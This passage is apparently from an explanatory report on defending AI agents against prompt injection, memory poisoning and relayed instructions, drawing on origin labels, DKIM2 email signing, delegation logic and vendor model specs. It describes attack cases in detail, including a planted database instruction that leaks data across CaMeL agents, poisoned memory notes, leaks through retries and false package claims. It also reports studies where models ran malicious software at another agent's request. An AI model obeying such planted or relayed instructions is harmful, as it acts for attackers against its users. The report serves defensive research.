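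AGATE also wrongly denied some legitimate actions. It issued eight denials across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five came from legitimate reuse of a file's content, two came from file names that happened to match, and one was correct under the configured rules. Zhang and colleagues counted denials rather than failed tasks, so the agents may have finished some of the tasks anyway. Matching short fragments seems to block honest work and miss attacks because honest work with documents involves a lot of copying and an attack need not involve any.

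### Adding the user's authority

PACE, published in October 2026, combines origin tracking with permission checks. Before each tool call, it builds a graph of the recorded routes by which untrusted or secret content could reach a harmful effect, and looks for a minimum cut that would block them all. Separately, it checks the call's effects, such as its target and its budget, against permissions compiled from the user's authenticated request. Nothing the agent reads or writes can widen those permissions.

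Li and colleagues switched PACE's parts on and off in 1,167 cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. On the AgentDojo cases, cutting routes alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also reduced completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. The permission check alone also stopped every attack, and 64.6% of tasks were still completed, compared with 67.2% for the full system. Origin alone therefore gave security mainly by stopping most of the work, and the system needed the user's request to tell wanted payments from unwanted ones. On the full benchmark, the most successful group of attacks succeeded against PACE 0% to 8.1% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 48% to 100% without a defence. An adaptive search, which adjusted its attacks to the defence, failed on all 30 targets, though this result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4%.

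If the permission check approves a call that the route check would block, the version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested allows the call, and the proof that untrusted content has no route to it no longer applies. PACE also misses paraphrased protected values, so a reworded secret could get through in an email that the user asked for, though a reworded request for an unauthorised payment should still fail the permission check.

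### What a label clears

Suppose an agent reads the user's request, emails from A and B, and a web page by C, and then tries to make a hostile payment. The label lists the user, A, B and C. It does not list D, whose document stayed in a variable that no model opened, so an investigator can rule out D. But the label does not show which of the other four wrote the instruction. On Microsoft's platform, labels would have shown Bob that Alice might be behind Charlie's questions, but so might anyone else whose messages were in Charlie's context after weeks of conversation.

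A source's place on the list doesn't show that it is to blame or that it gave the agent good grounds for acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish influence from support in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

Clearing D depends on complete tracking, which can fail in several ways. One is that the starting labels may be wrong. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so transaction amounts counted as trusted. In one banking task, the agent changed the user's password because an amount looked suspiciously large, and the label on that decision stayed clean. If an outsider had chosen the amount, they would have been wrongly cleared.

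A tool can also act where labels aren't tracked. The postmark-mcp package added its hidden recipient in its own code, after a label check on the agent's call would have approved the email. An investigator relying on the call's label would have cleared the source. An email that persuades an agent not to send a warning also leaves no output to label.

### Over-labelling, and who may raise a label

Labels only accumulate under the join rule, so a long-running agent ends up with nearly everything marked untrusted, a problem called over-labelling. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), records each model output as depending on every message in the history the model received. Extra links cause needless blocking, but a missing link would prevent the policy from accounting for part of what happened. On AgentDojo, an agent that relied on repeating the user's prompt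 completed 83.7% of harmless tasks. Adding FORGE's provenance policy reduced that to 62.5%, while a stricter information-flow policy reduced it to 33.2%. The provenance policy also cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%.

Such rules unavoidably block some work. Many AgentDojo banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted. Other losses come from poor planning. In one Slack task, FIDES's planner fetched a list of channels it did not need, which lowered the trust level of its context. Costa and colleagues point to a way to make labels less restrictive by identifying which messages influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone.

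The other remedy is for somebody to raise the label. Security researchers call this endorsement when untrusted data becomes trusted, and declassification when secret data becomes public. The agent's model is a poor choice to do this, because the suspect text may have persuaded it. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit step in the program, so a reviewer can find and question it. They also prove that endorsing data does not weaken the protection of secrets. AGATE accepts approval only from the operator's settings or from an approval event in the software that runs the agent, never from a document that mentions an approval. By default, each approval covers one exact set of arguments, lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses.

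Shim and colleagues still rely on a model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, but they run it outside the agent's conversation, where the outsider's framing of the task does not reach it. Their system completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while the best defence they compared it with completed 75.9%.

Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop, which the tracker does not cover. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can leak one bit. Twenty well-chosen retries would be enough to find a bank balance between zero and a million pounds, to the nearest pound.

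Text can also gain a more trusted label because two pieces of software differ in what they use that label to cover. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, and the database contained a planted instruction. The instruction never reached the orchestrator's planner, but the planner's program pasted the summary into a message to the notification agent, which treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's request. The notification agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Labels can similarly be lost when an agent saves text to shared memory without them.

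The fix was to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to keep the labels attached to the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and never with the two channels. This works because every agent runs the same interpreter, which blocks anything a tool returned from entering the instruction channel.

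## Keeping the record of origin as content passes between parties

When a message passes from one company to another, the first company's software can no longer track its labels, so the record of its origin has to travel with the message in a form the next company can check. Email operators have worked on this problem much longer than agent builders have. Most of their trouble has come from ordinary mailing lists and forwarding services, which edit and resend other people's messages for good reasons.

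### How a mailing list breaks a signature

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets a domain sign the email it sends. The sending server computes hashes, short fingerprints that change if the text changes, and signs them with a private key. The domain publishes the matching public key in DNS, the internet's directory of names, so any receiver can check the signature.

Suppose the supplier posts to a mailing list, which adds its own name to the subject line and an unsubscribe footer to the message. The receiver then computes different hashes, so the signature fails. It would have failed the same way if the list had replaced the supplier's bank details. The receiver can tell that something changed after signing, but not what changed or who changed it.

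SPF, an older check, compares the sending server's network address with a list published by the author's domain. It also fails when a message is forwarded, because the forwarder's address is not on that list. DMARC, a policy built on both checks, requires at least one to pass for a domain that matches the visible From address. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) explains that a legitimate message can therefore look unauthenticated even when the intermediary did nothing wrong.

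### What ARC forwarders sign

ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) is an experimental attempt to fix this. Each participating forwarder records the results of the checks it ran when the message arrived, signs the message in its current form, and seals its record together with those of earlier forwarders. The final receiver still finds a broken DKIM signature, but also has the list's signed statement that the signature was valid when the message reached the list.

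The receiver has to trust the forwarder's statement that the supplier's signature passed. A hostile forwarder could write an email itself, record that the supplier's signature had passed, and sign the result. Every ARC check would succeed, because the checks verify only that the forwarder made the statement. ARC also doesn't record what a forwarder changed, so the receiver can't undo the changes and check the supplier's signature itself.

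Receivers therefore needed a way to judge thousands of forwarders. Adams and Levine report that after ten years the experiment had produced no reputation system that worked across the internet, and that early adopters relied on lists of approved forwarders. ARC was useful inside single organisations, where the operator controlled all the servers.

### Changes that a receiver can undo

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes a replacement that requires less trust in the forwarder. The author's server attaches hashes of the message and a signature. A forwarder that edits the message adds new hashes and a "recipe" for recovering the version it received, then signs. If the supplier's message had ten lines and the list added a three-line footer, the recipe is to copy lines 1 to 10. The receiver follows the recipe and compares the result's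 hash with the supplier's. A match shows that the supplier signed the first ten lines and the list added the rest. If a forwarder deletes or replaces a line, its recipe has to supply the original.

Each signature normally also covers the sending and receiving addresses for that hop, or transfer of the message from one system to the next. The sender's domain at each hop has to match a recipient's domain at the hop before. This is meant to stop replay, in which a spammer gets a reputable domain to sign one malicious message and then resends it to many people with the signature intact. Under DKIM2, the resent message fails the address check unless the spammer signs it as an intermediary. A message also fails if any of its signatures is more than 14 days old.

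Some edits to the body cannot be undone. For example, a security gateway may remove content that its operator does not want passed on, even inside a recipe. The gateway can declare that the earlier body is unrecoverable, but the message then fails full verification. The receiver has to decide whether to trust the gateway, and may do so because it has a contract with the operator.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the internet's technical standards. On its DMARC mailing list, a contributor signing as Ale warned that a spammer could take a legitimate post, replace all its text, record the difference correctly and sign the result. Under the draft's rules, such a message can pass with the original author's address still on the From line. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not show whether the declared changes are harmless. A mail program that put a tick beside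 the supplier's name would seriously mislead its user.

On the same list, Clayton said DKIM2 aims to limit trust in intermediaries to contractual relationships and the detection of replay. That seems right for the author's words, which the receiver can recover and check. But the receiver still has to judge how trustworthy the list is when deciding whether to believe the three lines it added.

The recipes are disputed. *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), a separate proposal, argues that signing the addresses at every hop is enough to meet the main threats and that body recipes add significant complexity. Without the recipes, a receiver could still see which forwarder changed the body, but it could not see what had changed, a weakness ARC also had.

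### Where ARC and DKIM2 stand

ARC is still formally an experiment. The charter on the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* page cites ARC's lack of uptake and gives the working group one task, to reclassify it as historic, with a milestone in November 2026. On 24 November, however, Touil (2026) reported in *IETF Puts ARC Retirement on Hold Until DKIM2 Is Finished* that the group's chair had proposed shelving the necessary document until DKIM2 is done. Despite the headline, this was only a proposal.

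DKIM2 is also unfinished. Clayton and colleagues published their latest version on 1 November 2026 as a working-group draft, which can still change. Stalwart, a mail-server developer, says it was the first to implement DKIM2, using an earlier draft. The IETF is preparing to sign mail on its own lists with DKIM2, starting with the list that discusses DKIM, according to Touil's *IETF to Test DKIM2 Signing on Its Own Mailing Lists* (2026). Those lists will rewrite the From address, which makes the conduit look like the author to anyone who reads only that line, but a DKIM2 recipe preserves the previous address.

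### Three hops, and whom each fault implicates

Suppose the supplier's message goes first to the mailing list, then to a college's forwarding service for former students, and finally to a reader's mailbox. The supplier adds signature 1. The list adds its footer, a recipe and signature 2. The college changes nothing and adds signature 3. Each signature covers the earlier signatures and the hashes recorded so far. The draft also forbids a forwarder to sign a message that fails verification, unless it has a private arrangement to do so. Leaving aside such arrangements and stolen keys, the reader's server can draw these conclusions:

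| What the reader's server finds | Whom it implicates |
|---|---|
| Everything passes, but the footer contains a fraudulent payment request | The list, because undoing its recipe removes the request |
| Undoing the list's recipe does not recover the text the supplier signed | The list, which misdescribed its edit or signed a message that was already wrong. The college signed without checking |
| Signature 1 is wrong; signatures 2 and 3 are valid | The supplier or the list may have caused the fault. The list and the college both signed over it |
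| Signature 2 is missing; the college's signature is valid | The college, which signed a broken chain. It may have removed the list's signature, or the list may never have signed |
| Signature 3 is missing, and the delivery address does not match signature 2 | Whoever delivered the message, which may be the college or a stranger replaying a copy |
| All the signatures are valid, but the text does not match the latest hashes | The college, which changed the text or signed without checking, unless the change happened on the last hop |

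The investigator's first suspect is the owner of the earliest valid signature that covers the fault, who either caused the fault or skipped a required check. Earlier parties may still be responsible. In the third row, the supplier may have sent a bad signature because of a configuration error, or the list may have damaged a good one. The message looks the same either way, but a copy from the supplier's outgoing mail server could show which happened.

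The record can also omit a faithful conduit, even when the chain passes every check, because a forwarder that leaves both the message and its addresses unchanged may choose not to sign. A forwarder can also discard the whole chain and start a new one. This erases the record of origin, although the forwarder must then use a From address that its own domain can authenticate.

### Tokens, agent cards and media files

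Agents often prove their permissions with OAuth, which lets a user give an app access to a calendar, for example, without sharing a password. The app receives an access token, a credential that the calendar service can check. RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020, describes how to exchange one token for another when work passes between programs.

Suppose Dana asks a travel assistant to book a flight, and the assistant hands the job to a booking agent, which calls a payment service. The token the payment service receives can name Dana as the subject and the booking agent as the current actor, with the travel assistant nested inside the booking agent's entry as an earlier actor. RFC 8693 requires the service to base access decisions on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. Earlier actors are listed for information only, so a later agent doesn't gain permissions because a well-regarded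 travel assistant came before it.

An investigator can use the nested names to reconstruct the delegation, but the whole list comes from the server that issues the token, so it is no more reliable than that server. The list also includes an actor only if its part in the work went through a token exchange. Alice steered Charlie with an ordinary direct message instead, so even a flawless token would have omitted her. The list records who received permission to act, but it contains no copy or hash of what anybody said.

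In the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card" giving its name, skills and network address. The agent's operator can sign the card, which helps other agents detect a forged or altered one. The signature doesn't cover the messages the agent later sends.

For photographs, video and audio, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard closer to DKIM2. A camera or editing program attaches a signed manifest that lists actions such as creating or cropping the file. The manifest includes a hash that ties the list to the content. The next program to edit the file can add its own manifest and keep the earlier one as an "ingredient". Unlike a DKIM2 recipe, the list of edits need not let the viewer reverse them. Manifests are also easy to lose. A screenshot of a picture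 does not carry the picture's manifest, for example, so a missing manifest is not evidence against anyone. And if somebody photographs a fake picture on a screen with a signing camera, the manifest will correctly record that the camera took the photograph, but this does not show that the pictured scene was real.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on applying existing identity standards to agents. Better identity checks would help against impostors such as the one on Discord.

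### When a deceived agent signs

DKIM2 would not have led Bob to Alice. A mailing-list server can produce a recipe because it can compare one incoming message with one outgoing message. But Charlie's questionnaire was a new message, so it would have carried signature 1 and no earlier history. A deceived agent signs in good faith, and its signature shows only who sent the text.

Asking Charlie to declare its influences would be a weak remedy, because the model may be unable to identify them and the attacker can tell it to leave them out. If Charlie attached Alice's signed instruction, Bob could at least see where the request came from, though verifying the chain would not settle whether the instruction has any authority. Label-tracking software outside the model would provide a more dependable record.

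### Memory that keeps its origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) proposed software of this kind for the notes that agents save between sessions. In Louck's example, a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent summarises the page in a note. Weeks later the user mentions backups, and the agent retrieves what looks like its own note and sends the list. The instruction no longer appears to come from a hostile source because a trusted component summarised the page.

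Louck's monitor gives each stored item an origin, a scope, a time of writing and a limit on the actions it can support. The origin is the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself, or untrusted outside content. The monitor assigns it based on the channel the content arrived through, never on the content's wording. Outside content cannot support any consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. The agent's own notes can inform an answer, and content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action. A note based on outside content keeps the outside label, much as labels combine inside FIDES.

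An agent sometimes has to act on outside information, such as a new account number in a genuine invoice. The monitor allows the payment if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the number. Otherwise it asks the user for approval. An approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount, so an attacker cannot obtain it for one payee and then substitute another. The monitor records its decisions in a log where each entry contains a hash of the previous one, which exposes later edits.

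The monitor treats a tool's output as untrusted if any of its inputs were untrusted, but GitHub's server could return the hostile issue in response to a trusted request. The design handles that case only if the operator leaves the server off the list of tools whose output counts as trusted, which makes everything else the server returns untrusted too.

#### What the proof covers

Louck checked the design with a program that explored every reachable state of a model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. In all 3,270 states, no item of outside origin authorised a consequential action without either two independent trusted confirmations or fresh approval from the user. Louck also defined a set of conditions that includes this rule, and a further check found that no single step from any state meeting them could break the rule. Louck then argues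 by hand that the result holds for any number of slots and sessions, but this argument has not yet been verified by machine.

The proof shows that laundering fails if the origin labels stay correct. In its model, paraphrasing an item changes its text but not its origin, so the proof doesn't show whether a real monitor can work out which sources went into a note. It also doesn't cover biased answers, where the agent takes no consequential action, or memory shared between agents.

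Louck tested the monitor on eight models, all now superseded. Without a defence, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time. The three laundering methods were summarising, passing content through a trusted tool, and planting several items that appeared to confirm one another. With the monitor, none of the 192 attempts at each method succeeded. A defence that traced which items derived from which still let through 47%. A defence labelled as similar to CaMeL and FIDES did no better than no defence, but Louck represented it with a rule that treats all stored memory as clean. The result is therefore good evidence for saving labels along with notes, but weak evidence about either system. In a separate test with Mem0, a commercial memory product that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded half the time without the monitor and in none of 96 attempts with it.

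#### What it costs

Each check takes 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds to ask a language model whether a note looks malicious. The larger drawback is that the monitor interrupts the user. The undefended agent automatically carried out every legitimate action based on an unconfirmed outside value, while the monitored agent carried out none without asking the user. Louck reports no loss of useful work because a request for confirmation does not count as a failure. When Louck removed the route that lets confirmed outside information support an action, task success fell from 96% to 77%. Nobody has measured how often two independent sources are available in practice.

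The confirming sources also have to be independent, as with the untrusted gateways in MIRROR. In a test on three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. When the same organisation ran both sources, the attacker still succeeded 67% of the time if the monitor counted them separately, but never if it counted them as one. Requiring three sources stopped an attacker who controlled two, but led to more requests for confirmation.

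A record of origin with only four possible values can show an investigator that a note came from outside, but not which of a thousand web pages supplied it. To find the author, the investigator would also need the page's address and a copy of its text saved when the agent first read it, because the attacker may have changed the page since.

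## Deciding whether to act on a relayed instruction

A complete record of origin would show Bob that Alice wrote an instruction and Charlie passed it on. Bob would still have to decide whether either of them has the authority to direct him, because a valid signature does not confer that authority.

Suppose Helen runs a small events firm with two agents. A scheduling agent keeps her calendar and reads her mail, and a purchasing agent can spend the firm's money. The scheduling agent writes to the purchasing agent, "Helen has approved the deposit for the hall. Please pay it." Helen may well have approved it, but the scheduling agent may have misunderstood her, or a stranger's email may have prompted it to send the message.

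### The logic of "says"

Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin set out a logic for such cases in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993). Its parties can be people, programs or machines, and their statements include requests such as "pay the deposit".

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A says s | The receiver can attribute s to A. The statement may still be false, or A may have no right to make the request |
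| B quoting A says s | B says that A says s |
| B speaks for A | The receiver may treat anything B says as A's own statement |
| A controls s | If A says s, the receiver may act on s; in symbols, (A says s) ⊃ s, where ⊃ means "implies" |

The purchasing agent needs five steps to get from the message to a payment:

| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scheduling agent says that Helen says "pay" | The message |
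| 2 | The scheduling agent, when quoting Helen, speaks for Helen | A grant from Helen |
| 3 | Helen says "pay" | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Helen controls "pay" | The firm's payment rules |
| 5 | Pay | Steps 3 and 4 |

Without step 2, the purchasing agent knows only what the scheduling agent said. The scheduling agent can't supply that step itself, because "Helen lets me pass on her approvals" is another of its own claims about Helen. Helen has to give that permission herself, for example in the purchasing agent's standing instructions. If the scheduling agent instead forwards an approval that Helen signed, the purchasing agent can start from step 3 without that permission.

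Step 4 is a separate check because a relay can honestly report an approval that the approver had no authority to give. For example, a purchasing agent might receive an accurate report that a junior colleague approved a £4,000 deposit, when that colleague may only approve up to £200.

The grant in step 2 is narrower than letting the scheduling agent speak for Helen in general, which would turn its own suggestions into her orders. But the narrow grant doesn't protect against a dishonest agent, which can quote Helen as saying anything. She can limit the damage by letting the agent control "Helen says s" only for certain statements s, such as bookings under £200.

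Later authorisation languages also separate a statement from its speaker. In one of them, DKAL, when q says "foo", the listener "learns only that q said foo" (quoted in Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026, *Standing, Not Truth*).

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes what happens when a system loses track of who is asking. Hardy called it a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the operating system let it write to files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

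The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, because it controlled the directory. The operating system treated the request as the compiler's own. If the request had been marked as relayed from the customer, the system could have checked the customer's permission and refused. Hardy favoured capabilities, references that name a file and carry the permission to use it. With these, the customer could only have given the compiler access to files the customer could already write to.

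The agent in the GitHub demonstration was a deputy of this kind, since it used its own access to private repositories on behalf of a stranger who had none. Helen's purchasing agent is exposed in the same way because it can spend money and the scheduling agent can't. The list of actors in an access token helps keep track of the original requester, provided that the service receiving the token checks what that requester may do.

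### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three types of principal, the parties who may direct Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Other agents, documents, search results and tool results are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions from them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but decide what to do based on what its principals want.

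A party's role depends on its position in the conversation, so an instance of Claude can be a principal too. When one instance directs several subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and they may follow its instructions. Their replies count only as input. If a subagent writes that "the user approved the deletion", that is a report of an approval, and the directing instance must weigh it like any other report.

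The downward half of this rule is risky because, if a planted instruction takes over the directing agent, its subagents receive the attacker's instructions from a party they are supposed to obey. Something similar happened in the test where an orchestrator pasted database text into a message and the notification agent treated all of it as the user's request. A subagent that followed only the role rule would have made the same mistake. Askell and colleagues do ask Claude to use discernment where roles are unclear, and they expect to publish more detailed guidance on multi-agent systems.

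Operators can give users more trust, but never more than the operators themselves have. The same limit makes sense for a relay, and step 4 applies it to Helen's junior colleague.

Claude should also be warier of unverified requests to unlock a behavior than of unverified requests for more caution. In the constitution's example, the operator allows Claude to swear, but the user's message contains an instruction not to, supposedly from the operator. Claude can comply, since it would stop swearing if the user asked. It doesn't need to know who sent a request if it would accept that request from the least trusted possible sender.

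### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The structure of authority is largely unchanged. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). When instructions conflict, the model follows the one with the higher authority, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explained in March 2026.

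An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2025, gave no authority by default to tool outputs, quoted text or attached files, which closely matches Anthropic's rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the revised Spec and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". He also notes a new rule against using delegation or indirect action to get around a prohibition. That rule addresses the confused deputy problem by constraining the agent that makes the request. For example, an agent that may not make payments should not ask a colleague with a payment tool to make one for it.

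KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new edition of the Model Spec that is close to Helen's case. An agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details change. The user delegated routine payments, and the agent does not extend that permission to a new payee. Under another rule, a preference the model has inferred from context cannot override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If Helen had told the purchasing agent to check, it could not reason that she usually approves halls and so must have approved this one.

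In the other direction, Mowshowitz reports that the principle on controlling and communicating side effects dropped from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, which a user can override. In March, OpenAI said this guidance favours reversible approaches and actions in proportion to the objective. A user can now explicitly set it aside, so it matters more whether an instruction to do so came from the user or through a relay.

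### What models do when another agent asks

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In its own tests, overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and models also got better at respecting the chain of command. Those totals cover everything in the Spec, including tone, so they are little evidence of how models handle requests that arrive through other agents.

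Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested such requests in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) by trying to get agents to run malicious software on their host machines, either by asking directly or by having another agent ask. In the first version of the paper, seven of 17 models complied with the direct request and 14 with the other agent's. In a revised version with 18 models, 17 complied with the direct request and all 18 with the other agent's. Both versions show that these models trusted peers far too much, but because the gap almost disappeared in the revision, it is unclear whether they trusted peers more than users. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

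Even software designed to check approvals can misjudge them. Kelly, in *AI Agent Permissions*, quotes an August 2026 post by Anthropic about the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the post, when the classifier that screens actions lets a dangerous one through, it has found "approval-shaped evidence" without checking what the consent was for. A sentence such as "Helen has approved the deposit" is this kind of evidence.

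Telling a model who wrote a passage may not stop it from relying on the passage's false claims. Louck and colleagues tested this with agents that choose software packages. Each of their 72 test cases pairs two competing packages, and the description of one contains a false claim about the other, such as that its developers have stopped maintaining it. The agent chose the package whose description contained the false claim all 72 times. When every description was presented as a statement by its publisher, the agent repeated the attribution but still reasoned from the claim, and it made the same wrong choice in all 72 cases. With the strongest labelling the researchers could build, 4.2% of the attacks still succeeded, and the labelling disrupted more honest choices than deleting the sentence with the false claim did.

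A valid signature barely helped either. With one attached, the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases, and in half its replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. That fits the earlier finding that delegation credentials made some agents more compliant but no better at spotting falsehoods. Software outside the model has to act on the author's identity, because the model may identify the author correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

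### Four conditions for a faithful action

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a position paper from May 2026, proposes four conditions for that software to enforce, which must all hold at once. The examples here apply them to Helen's firm.

| Condition | What it requires | A violation at Helen's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | The purchasing agent pays because a stranger's email told the scheduling agent to request it |
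| Data-flow integrity | Sensitive data never reaches an unauthorised destination through a tool call | The booking form that goes to the hall includes the firm's client list |
| Judgment integrity | Text that is irrelevant to the right answer does not change the decision | The agent picks a hall because its web page boasts that all the best planners use it |
| Tool integrity | Each component does only what it advertises | The payment tool secretly copies card numbers to its developer |

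The paper argues that the four conditions are sufficient because an agent does only three things: it reasons, constructs an action, or runs a component. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data-flow integrity protect the construction of actions, and tool integrity protects the running of components. None of the defences the paper reviews meets all four conditions. CaMeL, which plans before it reads outside text, fully meets the instruction and data-flow conditions but doesn't address judgment or tool integrity.

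Instruction integrity allows for relayed instructions. If a user tells an agent to "follow this recipe", the steps in the recipe are authorised within the scope the user delegated. If Helen said on Monday, "Get the conference organised," then almost everything her agents do that week traces back to her instruction, including a payment that a fraudster suggested. Her instruction started the process, but whether she agreed to the payment depends on what she delegated.

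The condition on judgment is the hardest to enforce. The paper writes it as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d is the data the agent must read, δ is added text that does not change the correct answer, and J is the agent's decision. To enforce it, a system would need to know which text leaves the correct answer unchanged. With a false statement that a rival package is no longer maintained, that means knowing that the statement is false.

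### Standing to make a claim

Louck and colleagues (October 2026) avoid this problem by checking who is entitled to make a claim. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's abandoned. This check takes only a lookup in the registry, which already records who published each package, whereas confirming that a project is abandoned requires knowing its maintainers' plans.

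Between them, the 12 published defences compared with this check examine whether text came from a trusted source, whether it swayed the decision, and whether the resulting action serves the user. The false claim gets past all of them because it arrives through a legitimate channel, package descriptions are supposed to influence the choice, and the user did ask for a package. This differs from a confused deputy attack because the agent is acting for its own user, though on a false premise.

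The standing check flagged only 0.9% of ordinary pairs of descriptions. When Louck and colleagues used it to decide which entries to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest selections. On 13 further agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and deleting the flagged sentence reduced that to 10.3%. The check doesn't cover false claims that publishers make about their own products, because publishers have standing to make those claims. It also misses text that changes what the agent looks for in a package, because that text isn't about any of the candidates.

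The idea carries over to approvals fairly naturally, though Louck and colleagues tested only the choice of packages. Helen has standing to state that she approves a payment. The scheduling agent has standing to describe the calendar it keeps, but "Helen approves" is a claim about somebody else's decision, and it needs her grant. (Whether to *believe* a relayed factual claim, such as the date of the conference, is a separate matter of the relay's reliability.)

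### The hall deposit

The purchasing agent can check with Helen, but that takes her time and may delay the booking. Let p be the chance that the relayed approval is false or does not cover this payment, U the money the firm could not recover if so, and c the cost of asking. If asking always reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when

p × U > c

Suppose that 2% of relayed approvals are wrong and that interrupting Helen normally costs £3. These figures are invented to show how the answer shifts.

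| Action | U | p × U | c | Cheaper on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the hall, with a £10 cancellation fee | £10 | £0.20 | £3 | Act |
| Pay a non-refundable deposit | £4,000 | £80 | £3 | Ask |
| Pay the same deposit while Helen is on a flight and another customer is about to take the hall | £4,000 | £80 | £500 | Act |

The urgency in the third row should raise p, because a fraudster would also claim urgency to make asking seem more expensive. If more than one in eight such urgent messages is false, asking is the cheaper choice even at £500. The purchasing agent may also have heard about the rival customer only from the scheduling agent. It could check with the hall directly, using contact details it already holds, and ask for a short reservation, which would be easy to undo.

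The agent also can't use this arithmetic to override Helen's limits. If she requires her own confirmation for any payment over £500, the agent should wait for it and perhaps lose the hall. The formula is more useful to Helen for setting limits in advance. At p = 2% and c = £3, the break-even loss is £3 ÷ 0.02 = £150, so she might let the scheduling agent relay approvals that put no more than £150 at risk.

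Helen needs a cap on the total as well as a limit on each payment. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the scheduling agent could relay 50 false approvals of £100 each and take £5,000 without exceeding the limit. The 2% figure can't be relied on here, because once an attacker has taken over the relay, all its approvals may be false at once.

When the purchasing agent asks Helen for approval, it has to use a channel that the scheduling agent doesn't control. Otherwise it will just get another "Helen says yes" from the same relay. The request should name the payee, the amount and the date. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* state that an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, "never a goal", and tell designers to recheck the conditions just before acting. If the price of the hall rises from £4,000 to £4,600 after Helen agrees, the purchasing agent needs to ask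 again.

People also approve things they shouldn't. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which has a commercial interest in agent controls, reports that human approvers missed one in three agent threats across 409,000 decisions. If Helen caught only two in three false approvals, the break-even loss for asking her would rise from £150 to £225. For larger sums, a second safeguard such as a supplier register would make more sense than asking her twice.

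Suppose the scheduling agent instead relays, "Helen says to hold off on the deposit." Anthropic's rule suggests less wariness here, which is right for most payments because a short delay rarely matters. But an unverified request for caution is safe to follow only when waiting does little harm. If the hall is about to go to someone else, a false instruction to wait costs the firm £500.

### Keeping delegation useful

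One objection is that checking relayed instructions defeats the purpose of having agents. If the purchasing agent refused every relayed instruction, Helen would have to confirm each booking herself, and the scheduling agent would do little more than record appointments. The tests of origin tracking support this objection, because systems that never let outside text lead to an action also blocked most of the legitimate work.

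Under the published rules, an agent that treats an instruction as information may still act on it when its principal's wishes support doing so. If Helen has told the purchasing agent to book whatever rooms the scheduling agent requests, up to £150 each, she has already approved a request for a £90 room. The purchasing agent doesn't need to ask her again, but it does need to check that the request falls within what she approved.

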